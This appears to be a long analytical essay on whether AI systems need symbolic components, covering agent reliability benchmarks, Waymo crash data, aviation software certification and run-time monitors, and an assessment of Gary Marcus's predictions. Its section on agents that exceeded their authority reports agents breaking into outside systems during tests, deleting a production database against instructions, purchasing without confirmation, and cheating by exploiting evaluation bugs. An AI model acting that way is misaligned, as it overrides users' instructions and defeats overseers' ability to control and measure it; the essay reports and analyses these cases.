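In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University tested consistency directly by running 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline and can issue refunds or change bookings. GAIA's tasks are more open-ended and involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. Where a model allowed it, the researchers switched off the random choice of words, so that any variation came from the computation itself.

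They score the consistency of outcomes on a task as

$$C = (2\hat{p}-1)^2$$

where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes out of five give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. An earlier version of the formula gave 0 to every task without a unanimous result, so the figures in their first preprint made agents look less consistent than they were.

An agent that fails a task on all five runs gets the same consistency score, 1, as an agent that succeeds on all five, because the score measures only whether the outcomes match. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent completes 16.7 percent of tasks and scores 0.80 for consistent outcomes, while the most accurate completes 80 percent and scores 0.85. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run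 because they have more ways of solving a problem.

GPT-5.5, among the newest models tested, completed 79.5 percent of the airline tasks with an outcome consistency of 0.829, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Princeton University's *Agent* page on the same model gives an overall consistency score of 0.84 for the airline tasks and 0.61 for GAIA. The overall score also counts whether the agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time.

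An inconsistent agent would be less of a problem if users could tell which of its answers to check. When a success and a failure on the airline tasks were compared, GPT-5.5's stated confidence was higher for the success 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. That helps, but a manager who sent only the low-confidence cases to a person would still miss many failures.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress brought only small improvements in reliability, but their results can be read somewhat more favorably. Overall reliability rises from 0.69 at the bottom of the tracker to 0.87 at the top, which closes more than half of the gap to a perfect score. Whether that improvement seems small depends on the scale, and they acknowledge that their choice of measures is subjective. The low consistency scores on GAIA don't depend much on this choice, and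 GPT-5.5 was no more reliable than its predecessor on that benchmark.

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's more recent claim that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 percent of questions about spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard and attempts were independent, this would imply about 91 percent accuracy on a single attempt, since 0.91⁵ is roughly 0.625. If the model instead always gets some questions right and always gets others wrong, its accuracy on one attempt could be little higher than 62.5 percent. The two cases would need different remedies, because the model would be inconsistent in the first and unable to answer certain questions in the second.

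None of these tests compares an agent with and without symbolic components. The agents tested on GAIA could run code, but they still varied from run to run. An interpreter doesn't make a model consistent, because the model may write a different program each time.

### Agents that exceeded their authority

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into outside organizations' systems during security tests. In smaller, earlier cases that Rabanser and colleagues mention, a Replit coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

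Breaking into a protected system takes a good deal of competent reasoning, so poor reasoning doesn't explain the break-ins well. METR investigated OpenAI's case and concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. If so, they were pursuing either the wrong goal or a reasonable goal by unauthorized means. The software boundaries also failed, since the tests were supposed to keep the agents away from outside systems.

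METR (2026) saw a milder form of the same behavior in June, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those runs. This is a warning for supporters of symbolic checks, because the programs that grade such tasks are also exact checkers, and a checker offers little protection if the agent can pass by exploiting a flaw in it.

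Symbolic components can help most with preventing calculation errors and controlling which actions an agent may take. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in the airline tasks. A program that calculated refunds from the fare rules could prevent many of these, provided the agent gave it the right booking. The airline's policy also required the agent to verify a customer's identity. A developer can leave this check to the model, or have the booking system block all changes until it has a record of the check. Another language model judged that GPT-5.5 broke at least one of the rules in about 6 percent of tasks.

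The same distinction applies to the deleted database. An instruction in the prompt only influences what the model does, while a permission check determines whether its command runs. If the agent had lacked permission to delete the production database, it could not have done so, whatever its reasoning or goals. But agents often need such permissions for legitimate work, and somebody has to foresee which actions to forbid. Explicit boundaries are also not enough, since the summer's break-ins happened despite them.

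Explicit rules have much less effect on goals. They can block one unauthorized route, but they don't change what made the model look for it, which is a matter of training. Rabanser and colleagues raise the idea of a "verified wrapper" of small, verifiable components around an agent that developers can't verify. They add that rule-based monitors offer formal guarantees but cover few new kinds of failure, while a second language model used as a monitor would have the same weaknesses as the first.

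Whether this supports Marcus depends on how "symbolic component" is defined, as it did in the Claude Code dispute. Isolating a program from the internet is ordinary security that engineers would apply to any untrusted software, but a component that checks each proposed action against a written policy clearly meets the definition in the system version.

### Three designs for self-driving cars

Self-driving cars have a much better public record than agents, and their makers disagree about explicit rules. Tesla has gone furthest towards a purely neural design. It said in 2024 that version 12 of its driving software had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets with one network trained on video. Engineers call such a network end-to-end because it goes from camera images to driving decisions without hand-designed stages in between. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company,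 also relies on large networks but has described a separate layer that checks the path they propose. Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driving systems, published explicit safety rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in 2017.

| | Waymo | Tesla | Mobileye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers | Cameras | Cameras, with radar and lidar for driverless use |
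| Maps | Detailed maps of each service area | No detailed maps made in advance | Maps built from customers' cars |
| Explicit safety check | Check of the proposed path | Little public information | RSS rules |
| Supervision | No driver, with remote staff who can advise | Mostly a driver ready to take over | Mostly a driver |

RSS acts as a shield around the network that drives the car. For a car following another, the smallest safe distance is

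$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

The rear car travels at speed $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. The rule assumes the worst case, in which the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at $b_{\max}$, while the rear car accelerates at rate $a$ for its response time $\rho$. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least $b_{\min}$. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before braking, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

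Suppose both cars travel at 20 meters per second, or 45 miles per hour. The response time is half a second, the acceleration is 3 meters per second squared, and the braking rates are 4 for the rear car and 8 for the front one. Then

$$d = 10 + 0.375 + \frac{21.5^2}{8} - \frac{20^2}{16} = 43.2 \text{ meters}$$

The result is exact, but it changes a great deal with the inputs.

| Change in the example | Safe distance |
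|---|---|
| None | 43.2 m |
| A wet road limits the rear car's braking to 3 | 62.4 m |
| The front car is really traveling at 15 meters per second | 54.1 m |
| The rear car can brake as hard as the front one | 14.3 m |

In the third row, if a network estimated the front car's speed at 20, the rule would approve a gap of 43.2 meters, nearly 11 meters too short. In the last row, engineers who wanted the car to keep up with city traffic could justify a much smaller gap by assuming better brakes. People can easily inspect and debate these assumptions in the formula, but not in an end-to-end network.

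### Waymo's crash data

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crash rate per million miles with that of human drivers in the same places.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
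| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The top row is based on about 3 Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers. With so few crashes, Waymo's true rate could plausibly be three times as high, but even then it would be around 85 percent below the human rate. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to compare deaths alone.

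Waymo did this analysis itself, but it uses crash reports that federal rules require and publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. The method comes from peer-reviewed work, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered the first 56.7 million miles. The human figures cover passenger vehicles on the same kinds of road, excluding freeways, and Waymo weights them towards the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. They include drunk and distracted drivers, so they measure current traffic rather than careful driving.

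Waymo adjusts the human injury-crash rate upward because people don't report about 32 percent of these crashes to the police. This favors Waymo, increasing the difference from about 74 percent to 82. The other two rows have no such adjustment, although some of those crashes probably go unreported too. Newer cars have better safety features than the average car, but this seems to explain little of the difference. In a study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than people driving recent models.

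The gains vary by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, 96 percent fewer than the expected 404. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, only 48 percent fewer than the expected 169, and these made up almost half of Waymo's total. The count includes crashes regardless of fault, and a car that keeps a safe distance can still be hit from behind. RSS would not prevent this, since its rule about following distance applies only to the car behind.

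### Why the records don't isolate the architecture

If Tesla's network had a worse safety record than Waymo's system, that would not show that explicit rules make cars safer, because Waymo's cars also have lidar and detailed maps. Lidar may detect a pedestrian in the dark whom a camera misses, whether or not the car's software uses explicit rules.

Supervision distorts the comparison more. Suppose a system would crash once every 100,000 miles on its own, and an attentive driver prevents 19 of every 20 crashes. The recorded rate would be one crash every two million miles, 20 times better than the system alone. Crash rates for supervised Teslas therefore measure the driver and the network together. Waymo's cars have no driver, but they can request information from remote staff in unusual situations, and the company credits this with helping it expand safely.

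Crash rates also depend on location. In the areas where Waymo operates, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A driver who moved from San Francisco to Phoenix would seem more than three times as safe without driving any differently. Waymo's comparison accounts for this within its own cities, but it doesn't adjust for the time of day, and none of the cities has much snow.

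Waymo's record still shows that a system whose perception depends on neural networks can do a demanding job much more safely than average human drivers, at least on mapped city streets. But Waymo also uses an explicit symbolic component to check its proposed path, so its success is consistent with the system version without establishing it.

A driverless fleet run by an end-to-end network with no such check could refute that version for driving. If the fleet had no serious-injury crashes, it would need about 14 million miles to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate was below the human figure of 0.21 per million miles. Engineers would also have to confirm that no explicit component was checking the network's decisions. Tesla has not published enough about its software for outsiders to confirm this.

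Evidence for the usefulness version would be easier to get. A self-driving car company could record every time its rules overruled the network, then simulate what would have happened without the rules. If they prevented many crashes and rarely made the car brake for no reason, they would be worth having. Similarly, agent developers could have people judge which blocked commands would have done harm. The case for permission checks on agents is already strong without this evidence, since a check that takes a fraction of a second can prevent the loss of a database. But the published crash totals for self-driving cars don't show how many crashes the rules prevented.

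## What safety certification asks for

Before an airline can fly with a new flight computer, the manufacturer has to convince a regulator that its software is safe. Some supporters of symbolic AI expect this requirement to settle the dispute in practice, because industries such as aviation and medicine will need symbolic components if regulators can't approve neural networks. Marra and colleagues list certification among the main opportunities for neurosymbolic AI, because a symbolic layer can enforce a requirement every time the system runs, while an evaluation before release happens only once. Chiatti and colleagues add that methods for verifying networks directly often rely on simplified assumptions or require a lot of computation.

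Aviation is a good test of this argument, since its software rules are among the strictest.

### How regulators approve aircraft software

American, European and Canadian authorities mainly use a standard called DO-178C to approve software for commercial aircraft, according to *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023). The standard has five levels, from Level A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to Level E for software whose failure would not affect safety. Developers have to meet more objectives the closer their software is to Level A.

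Suppose a requirement states that the ground spoilers, panels that help slow an aircraft after landing, may deploy only if the pilot has armed them and either the wheels are spinning or the landing gear is compressed. The developer must be able to trace this requirement to the lines of code that implement it and the tests that check it. The developer must also be able to trace the code back to the requirement, because code with no requirement behind it might do something nobody intended.

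The tests also have to cover the structure of the code. At Level A, they must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, and four tests are enough to show that here.

| Test | Spoilers armed | Wheels spinning | Gear compressed | Spoilers deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the pilot armed the spoilers, tests 1 and 3 only in the wheels, and tests 3 and 4 only in the landing gear. If the tests written from the requirements never reach some branch of the code, either a requirement is missing or the code does something that isn't required.

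### Why learned weights don't fit

The code that runs a neural network is short because it repeats the same arithmetic for each layer. The network's behavior depends on its weights. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022), Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel consider it practically impossible to trace these weights to particular functions. A developer can't point to the weights that recognize a runway the way they can point to the line in conventional software that checks whether the spoilers are armed.

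The coverage tests fail in a different way, because a network passes them too easily. Every input goes through the same few lines of code, so a single test can cover all the code and meet the objective without revealing anything about how the network behaves on other inputs. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) lists this among the main obstacles to approval.

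A developer might try to classify the weights as data instead of code, like a configuration table. DO-178C allows this, but the developer then has to verify all the behavior the data produces. Dmitriev and colleagues think this is feasible for a small set of parameters and impossible for a large network.

They did find a way to approve a network at Level D, the lowest level at which a failure affects safety. They treat the trained network as a set of detailed design requirements that programmers turn into code. DO-178C has no objectives for these requirements at Level D, so nobody has to trace the weights. This solution is legitimate, but it works because the standard has few requirements at that level, not because it makes the network easier to understand.

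### A failure rate too low to test

Could a developer skip the tracing and simply test the network until it has proved itself? For large passenger aircraft, regulators usually expect a catastrophic failure less than once in a billion flight hours. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in a billion, the developer needs enough failure-free hours to bring this chance down to 5 percent:

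$$T = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda} = \frac{3.0}{10^{-9}} \approx 3 \text{ billion hours}$$

Testing one unit day and night would take about 342,000 years, and testing a thousand at once would take 342 years. One failure during testing would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours. Strictly speaking, retraining the network would mean starting again. Simulation is faster, but it only helps if the simulated flights include the rare conditions that would make the network fail in reality.

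The required testing falls quickly for less serious failures.

| Worst effect of a failure | Software level | Usual limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years |
| Hazardous | B | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,420 years |
| Major | C | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years |

A hundred units could complete the testing in the last row in about four months.

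The same calculation applies to handwritten software. The limits in the table are for failures of whole systems, and DO-178C doesn't assign a failure rate to software. Regulators accept careful development, with traced requirements and structural tests, as a substitute for a measurement that nobody could make. This substitute isn't available for neural networks, and testing won't replace it at the highest levels.

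One alternative is proof, which covers every input. Another is redundancy. If two systems each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if 1 percent of their failures have a common cause, both will fail about once in 10 million hours, which is a hundred times the limit for catastrophic failures. Two networks trained on the same images probably share many weaknesses. A network and a hand-written program may share fewer, which is a reasonable argument for combining them, though separately written programs also fail together. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 independently written versions of the same program and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict.

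Developers can also limit the network's authority so that its failure is less serious. Aviation has mostly taken this approach so far.

### Aviation's rules for learned components

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed "learning assurance" as a substitute for tracing requirements. In its March 2024 guidance, EASA directs developers to show that their data are correct and represent the conditions the system will meet, that the trained network performs well on new data, and that it remains reliable in all foreseeable conditions. One objective is a numerical bound on how much worse the network may do on new data. A two-year research project for EASA looked for practical ways to meet such objectives.

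Under the guidance, EASA will initially accept learned components only at the equivalent of Levels C and D, and those trained without labeled examples only at Level D. Those limits are consistent with the testing calculation, though EASA attributes them to limited experience and a lack of accepted methods for the higher levels.

The guidance also contains some of the best evidence for the argument for symbolic components. EASA reports that aviation's high safety standards are pushing "certain applicants towards a renewed set of knowledge-based AI approaches". It doesn't say how many applicants or what they are building, and it says most of the applications it receives still use machine learning.

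Symbolic AI would still face scrutiny. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a new version of the guidance that covers symbolic AI and reinforcement learning, and took comments until August 12. An unsigned summary, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), explains why symbolic AI needs its own guidance. In conventional software, people write every rule into the code, but a reasoning engine uses a knowledge base to draw conclusions that its developers may not have anticipated. The developers would therefore have to show that the knowledge base is correct and complete, much as developers of a neural network have to justify their data.

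None of this is binding yet. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act, according to its September 2026 account of its work. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026, but that account doesn't list one.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works case by case. Its best-known case is a tool from the aerospace company Collins that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The tool uses a small neural network in place of a calculation that needs much more computing power. It is Level D software because the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the company and the FAA agreed on what evidence would satisfy the existing rules: a description of the network and its operating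 conditions, its training data and procedure, and test results. This is a counterexample to the claim that regulators can't deal with neural networks, although the tool has little power to do harm.

The aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been working on a joint standard for machine learning since 2019. The first version, ED-324/ARP6983, will cover only Levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B. In August 2025, they were aiming to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), while EUROCAE's *WG-114* page listed it as a draft with a target date of December 31, 2026. The FAA is concerned that the draft concentrates on how developers build a network. It would like more evidence about the finished network, such as its expected error and how much small changes in the input affect its output.

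### Cars, medical devices and the EU AI Act

The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification for AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. Developers who follow it write an argument that the AI in a car is safe enough and support it with evidence about the data, the training, the tests and the car's behavior on the road. Manufacturers may use neural networks under the specification.

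A broader report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, appeared in January 2024 and covers AI in any safety function. It sorts AI technology into three classes: technology that existing safety standards can handle, technology that needs additional methods, and technology for which no adequate methods are known. Its suggestions include redundancy and a supervising function that keeps the AI within safe limits. The report contains no requirements, but the committee has been drafting a follow-up with requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

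The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finalized guidance in December 2024 that lets a manufacturer get advance approval for planned changes to an AI device, such as retraining it on new data. In January 2025, it published draft guidance on what to submit for approval, including how the device performs in different patient groups and how the manufacturer will monitor it in use. FDA guidance is not legally binding.

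Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate and robust enough for their purpose throughout their lifetime, and their instructions must state how accurate they are. Developers may achieve robustness with backups or fail-safe plans. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For aircraft, EASA instead brings the act's requirements into aviation rules.

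None of these texts requires symbolic methods. Most leave the design to the developer and specify what the developer has to show. A symbolic component may make some of that evidence easier to produce, so the rules could still favor symbolic methods.

### A monitor that can take over

Run-time assurance is a way for engineers to use a component they can't verify. In an aircraft, this complex component is in control most of the time. A simple monitor checks for danger and, if necessary, switches control to a simple backup. Engineers verify the monitor and the backup thoroughly and assume that the complex component may do anything. The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed an early form of run-time assurance, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. The standards body ASTM International has a standard for using run-time assurance in aircraft.

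Suppose a network flies a drone at 20 meters per second inside a fenced-off area of sky, and the backup can turn the drone with a sideways acceleration of 5 meters per second squared. The turning radius is

$$r = \frac{v^2}{a} = \frac{20^2}{5} = 80 \text{ meters}$$

If the drone is heading straight for the boundary and covers 10 meters in the half second it takes to switch to the backup, the monitor has to act at least 90 meters from the boundary. This distance doesn't depend on why the network is flying that way. A tailwind would carry the drone further, so engineers would have to add a margin.

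This can greatly reduce the testing problem. If the network needs rescuing once every 100 hours, and the monitor and backup fail in one rescue out of 10 million, the drone will leave its area once in a billion hours. Nobody could establish the one-in-10-million failure rate by testing alone, since that would take about 30 million rescues without a failure. But engineers can trace, test and perhaps formally verify a monitor of a few hundred lines. The network still has to be fairly good, because if it needed rescuing every hour, the drone would leave its area a hundred times as often.

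Current European guidance may limit this benefit. EASA doesn't allow developers to assign a lower level to one item inside an AI component on the grounds that other items in it protect that item. A monitor would probably have to be separate from the AI component to justify a lower level for the network.

The monitor is essentially a shield with a backup controller, so it counts as a symbolic component under the system version. But it is much more limited than the components most neurosymbolic proposals describe. It contains no general knowledge, does no reasoning beyond a little geometry, and plays no part in the network's training. Engineers would use the same design around a complicated hand-written program. If regulators required monitors, they would confirm a modest form of the system version, but not Marcus's 2020 plan for large stores of abstract knowledge.

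Run-time assurance also requires that a simple program can recognize the danger and that a safe action is always available. Satellite positioning can show whether a drone is near a boundary, but no simple program can check whether a network has correctly recognized a pedestrian. A safe action can also be unavailable, since a passenger aircraft can't stop in midair while someone investigates a problem.

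### Proving properties of a small network

Sometimes engineers can verify the network itself. Many networks use units that output max(0, z), meaning that they pass on a positive number and turn a negative one into 0. Take a tiny network with one input and two such units:

$$y = \max(0,\,x-1) + \max(0,\,3-x)$$

Suppose the safety requirement is that y never falls below 2. If x is less than 1, the first unit outputs 0 and y is 3 − x, which is more than 2. If x is between 1 and 3, both units are active and y is exactly 2. If x is greater than 3, the second unit outputs 0 and y is x − 1, which is also more than 2. These three cases prove that the requirement holds for every x, which no amount of testing could do because there are infinitely many inputs.

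The best-known real case is ACAS Xu, which tells drones how to avoid other aircraft. Its developers calculated a table of recommended maneuvers that took up about two gigabytes, too much for some aircraft computers. Researchers then trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in a few megabytes. Each network has 300 units. It takes five inputs, such as the other aircraft's distance and speed, and scores five possible instructions.

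With 300 units that can each be on or off, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, too many to check one by one. In 2017, Guy Katz and his colleagues at Stanford introduced Reluplex, a program that splits a unit into two cases only when it has to. They used it to prove, for example, that a network would not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was approaching from straight ahead within a specified range of distances. They also found inputs for which a network broke another requirement. Some of the checks took days.

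This result weakens the argument that networks can't be certified, because a proof about a network can be as rigorous as one about ordinary code. Reluplex is a symbolic solver, but it is used before the drone takes off, and the network then runs without it. The result therefore strengthens the case for symbolic tools in engineering, but not the case that the finished system needs symbolic components.

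ACAS Xu was an unusually favorable case. The networks were small prototypes, and their inputs were quantities with a clear physical meaning, so people could write down what should happen when another aircraft was straight ahead. A camera image consists of hundreds of thousands of numbers, and nobody has a formula for which combinations of them show a pedestrian. Researchers can prove that a small change to a particular image won't change the answer, but that doesn't show the answer was right. The proof also has to apply to the network as installed, and Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the trained model and the version on an aircraft's computer can differ in subtle ways.

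### Approval on clinical evidence

By early 2025, the FDA had authorized more than 1,000 devices that use AI. Many of them use neural networks to read medical images, and their manufacturers did not have to trace the networks' weights to requirements. This is the most direct evidence against the claim that regulated industries need symbolic components.

IDx-DR, which the FDA authorized in 2018, was one of the first AI medical devices to work without a doctor interpreting the image. It examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. In a trial of 900 patients, it correctly identified 87.4 percent of those with more than mild disease and 89.5 percent of those without. Not all authorized devices have evidence of this kind. Most manufacturers only have to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, often without a new clinical trial.

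A trial of this size was adequate because the device's errors were frequent enough to measure and their consequences were limited. A patient with a positive result sees an eye specialist, and one with a negative result gets another test later. But by the same calculation as for aircraft, even 900 correct results out of 900 would show only that the error rate was below about 1 in 300, with 95 percent confidence.

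## Dated predictions and how they turned out

Marcus and his opponents have made many predictions about later AI systems, and some are old enough to check. The predictions concern capability (what AI can do at all), reliability, or what developers will adopt. A person can be right about one and wrong about another, and the two sides often disagree about who was right because they are judging different kinds of prediction.

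### GPT-2 and the forecasts of 2020

Marcus based much of his 2020 case on sentences that GPT-2 completed badly. In one, someone had left clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet picked them up, and GPT-2 wrote that they were "at my mom's house". In another, six frogs sat on a log, two left and three joined, and GPT-2 gave the total as seventeen instead of seven. It also wrote that if you break a glass bottle of water, the water "will probably roll". The answers about the clothes and the frogs were a place and a number, as they should have been, but they didn't fit the situations described. Marcus doubted that more data would help. Google's chatbot Meena, trained on almost ten times as much text, named the same band as its favorite and its least favorite.

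Marcus predicted that systems without detailed internal models of the world would "forever resemble GPT-2", getting some things right but never becoming dependable. Current language models answer questions like these easily. That doesn't refute his prediction, which covers only systems without such internal models, because the Othello and taxi studies found that networks can learn partial ones. Marcus made a bolder prediction when he compared waiting for cognitive models and reasoning to emerge from larger training sets to "waiting for a miracle". That was too pessimistic, although the taxi model failed to track its location on long rides, which shows that a learned model can still be unreliable.

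Marcus also predicted that "within a few years" many people would wonder why deep learning had tried for so long to do without symbol manipulation. He deserves partial credit. Code interpreters and other tools are now standard in AI products, but Sutton still thought in 2025 that adding symbolic elements was probably a mistake. Marcus didn't specify how many people would have to change their minds for the prediction to come true.

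### The GPT-3 tests

In August 2020, Marcus and Davis argued in *GPT-3, Bloviator* that OpenAI's GPT-3 had no idea what it was talking about. They published all their tests in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020). OpenAI had refused them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the 157 tests. He ran most of them twice, once with GPT-3 always choosing the most probable text and once with some randomness. Davis and Marcus (2022) counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*. In the best-known failure, the prompt described a thirsty person who accidentally pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, and GPT-3 continued the story with "drink it. You are now dead."

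The 45 percent success rate is a poor measure of GPT-3's common sense in general, because Marcus and Davis designed the questions to be hard, tried them first on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped those that the game answered sensibly. They disclosed this but kept no record of the dropped questions. If they dropped as many questions as they kept, and GPT-3 would have answered 90 percent of the dropped ones correctly, its overall success rate would have been about 68 percent.

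The format of the tests also mattered, because GPT-3's task was to continue a text, and a sudden death is a reasonable continuation of some stories. In the LessWrong forum post *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, the writer gave GPT-3 some of Marcus's earlier examples as questions for Stephen Hawking, whom the prompt described as very smart. GPT-3 handled them all well. This suggests that it had more ability than the original tests revealed, but a system that needs such a prompt to answer sensibly isn't very reliable.

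In 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander retested six of the prompts on a newer version of GPT-3 and reported clear improvement. Davis and Marcus responded with further tests. Davis also posted *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022), which he described as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure, but not very drastically". He left out about ten correct answers to questions about one story.

Neither rerunning published failures nor searching for new ones measures progress well. Suppose a model answers every question correctly half the time, at random. If a critic publishes only its failures and someone reruns those questions, the model will get about half right and seem to have improved from 0 to 50 percent, even though it hasn't changed. Developers can also train a model on published failures, which may fix those examples and little else. But a critic who keeps looking will find new failures even if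 they have become much rarer. A fair test would run the old and new models on every question in a fixed, unpublished set.

### A bet about pictures

Alexander thought that larger models would fix such errors, and in June 2022 he bet a reader that this would happen with images. The test used five complicated scenes, including a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, an AI system could draw at least three of the scenes correctly in every detail, with ten attempts at each.

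The bet is relevant to the model version because the system has to attach each property to the right object, much as a program binds values to variables. Alexander claimed victory after three months with images from Google's Imagen, but withdrew the claim when readers disputed some of the images. In 2025, he claimed victory again, much more convincingly, with images from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Marcus was not a party to the bet. He replied to Alexander that correcting particular errors would not remove the underlying weakness. Alexander was right about capability, but the bet couldn't settle his disagreement with Marcus because a system could win with only 3 correct pictures out of 50, which requires very little reliability.

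### "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

In his 2018 appraisal of deep learning, Marcus suggested that the field "may well be approaching a wall". He titled a March 2022 essay in Nautilus *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, though the text was more cautious than the title. He wrote that deep learning "may already be running into scaling limits", and cited research in which larger models improved less on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He also pointed to a 2021 contest in NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time, in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entry three to one. He concluded that AI would very likely have to return to symbols.

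The title was wrong as a forecast about capability. OpenAI released GPT-4 a year later, and by 2026 systems built on language models had scored above 90 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and could complete some software tasks that take people 16 hours. Marcus's narrower claim that size alone would not be enough held up better. Much of the later progress came from reasoning models, which required a new kind of training as well as more computing power.

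Marcus has graded the essay twice. In March 2024, in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he went through it claim by claim, marked nearly everything "still true" or pending, and judged it "right on the money". Many of the claims, such as the one that deep-learning systems "frequently succumb to stupid errors", have no threshold for judging them true or false. He also counted retrieval-augmented generation as developers adopting symbolic techniques, as he had urged, although the usual version searches by comparing vectors.

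A year later, Marcus's *Five ways in which the last 3 months* argued that reasoning models had vindicated him because they were a new technique. He conceded that he had not anticipated how well a system like OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, might work. His argument is partly fair, but in 2022 he had recommended a particular new technique, and reasoning models are still neural networks. He also noted that DeepSeek used rules to grade some of its model's answers in training. As with training against Lean, this may support the usefulness version but not the system version.

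Marcus's essay is hard to score because "wall" can be read in more than one way. Many readers in 2022 took it to mean that progress would stop, while Marcus now emphasizes diminishing returns from pure scaling. Forecasting a model's score on a fixed test, given ten times the computing power, would have left less room for reinterpretation.

### Marcus's later forecasts

The table includes the forecasts most relevant to the dispute, with the version of the claim that each one bears on.

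| Kind and date | Forecast | Test | Outcome | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability, 2020 | Systems without detailed world models will "forever resemble GPT-2" | Dependable performance by such a system | Unclear which systems it covers | Model |
| Adoption, 2020 | Many will soon wonder why deep learning avoided symbols | None stated | Partly right | Usefulness |
| Capability, 2022 | Scaling may be reaching diminishing returns | None stated | Wrong about overall progress, partly right about size alone | Model |
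| Adoption, July 2024 | The generative AI bubble will begin to burst within 12 months | Investment and valuations | Wrong | None |
| Reliability, July 2024 | Generative AI's main reliability problems can never be solved | A reliable language model without symbolic help | Open, with no deadline | System |
| Reliability, January 2025 | Hallucinations will continue through 2025 | Any that cause trouble | Right, but easy to satisfy | Usefulness, weakly |
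| Adoption, January 2025 | Neurosymbolic AI will become much more prominent | Depends on the definition | Right if code interpreters count | Usefulness |

Marcus made his forecast about the bubble in the essay in which he praised AlphaProof. Within months, investors had valued OpenAI at more than $150 billion. Marcus admitted in *Review of past predictions* that he had been "flat out wrong about investors". He later placed the beginning of the end in September 2025, which would still be after his deadline.

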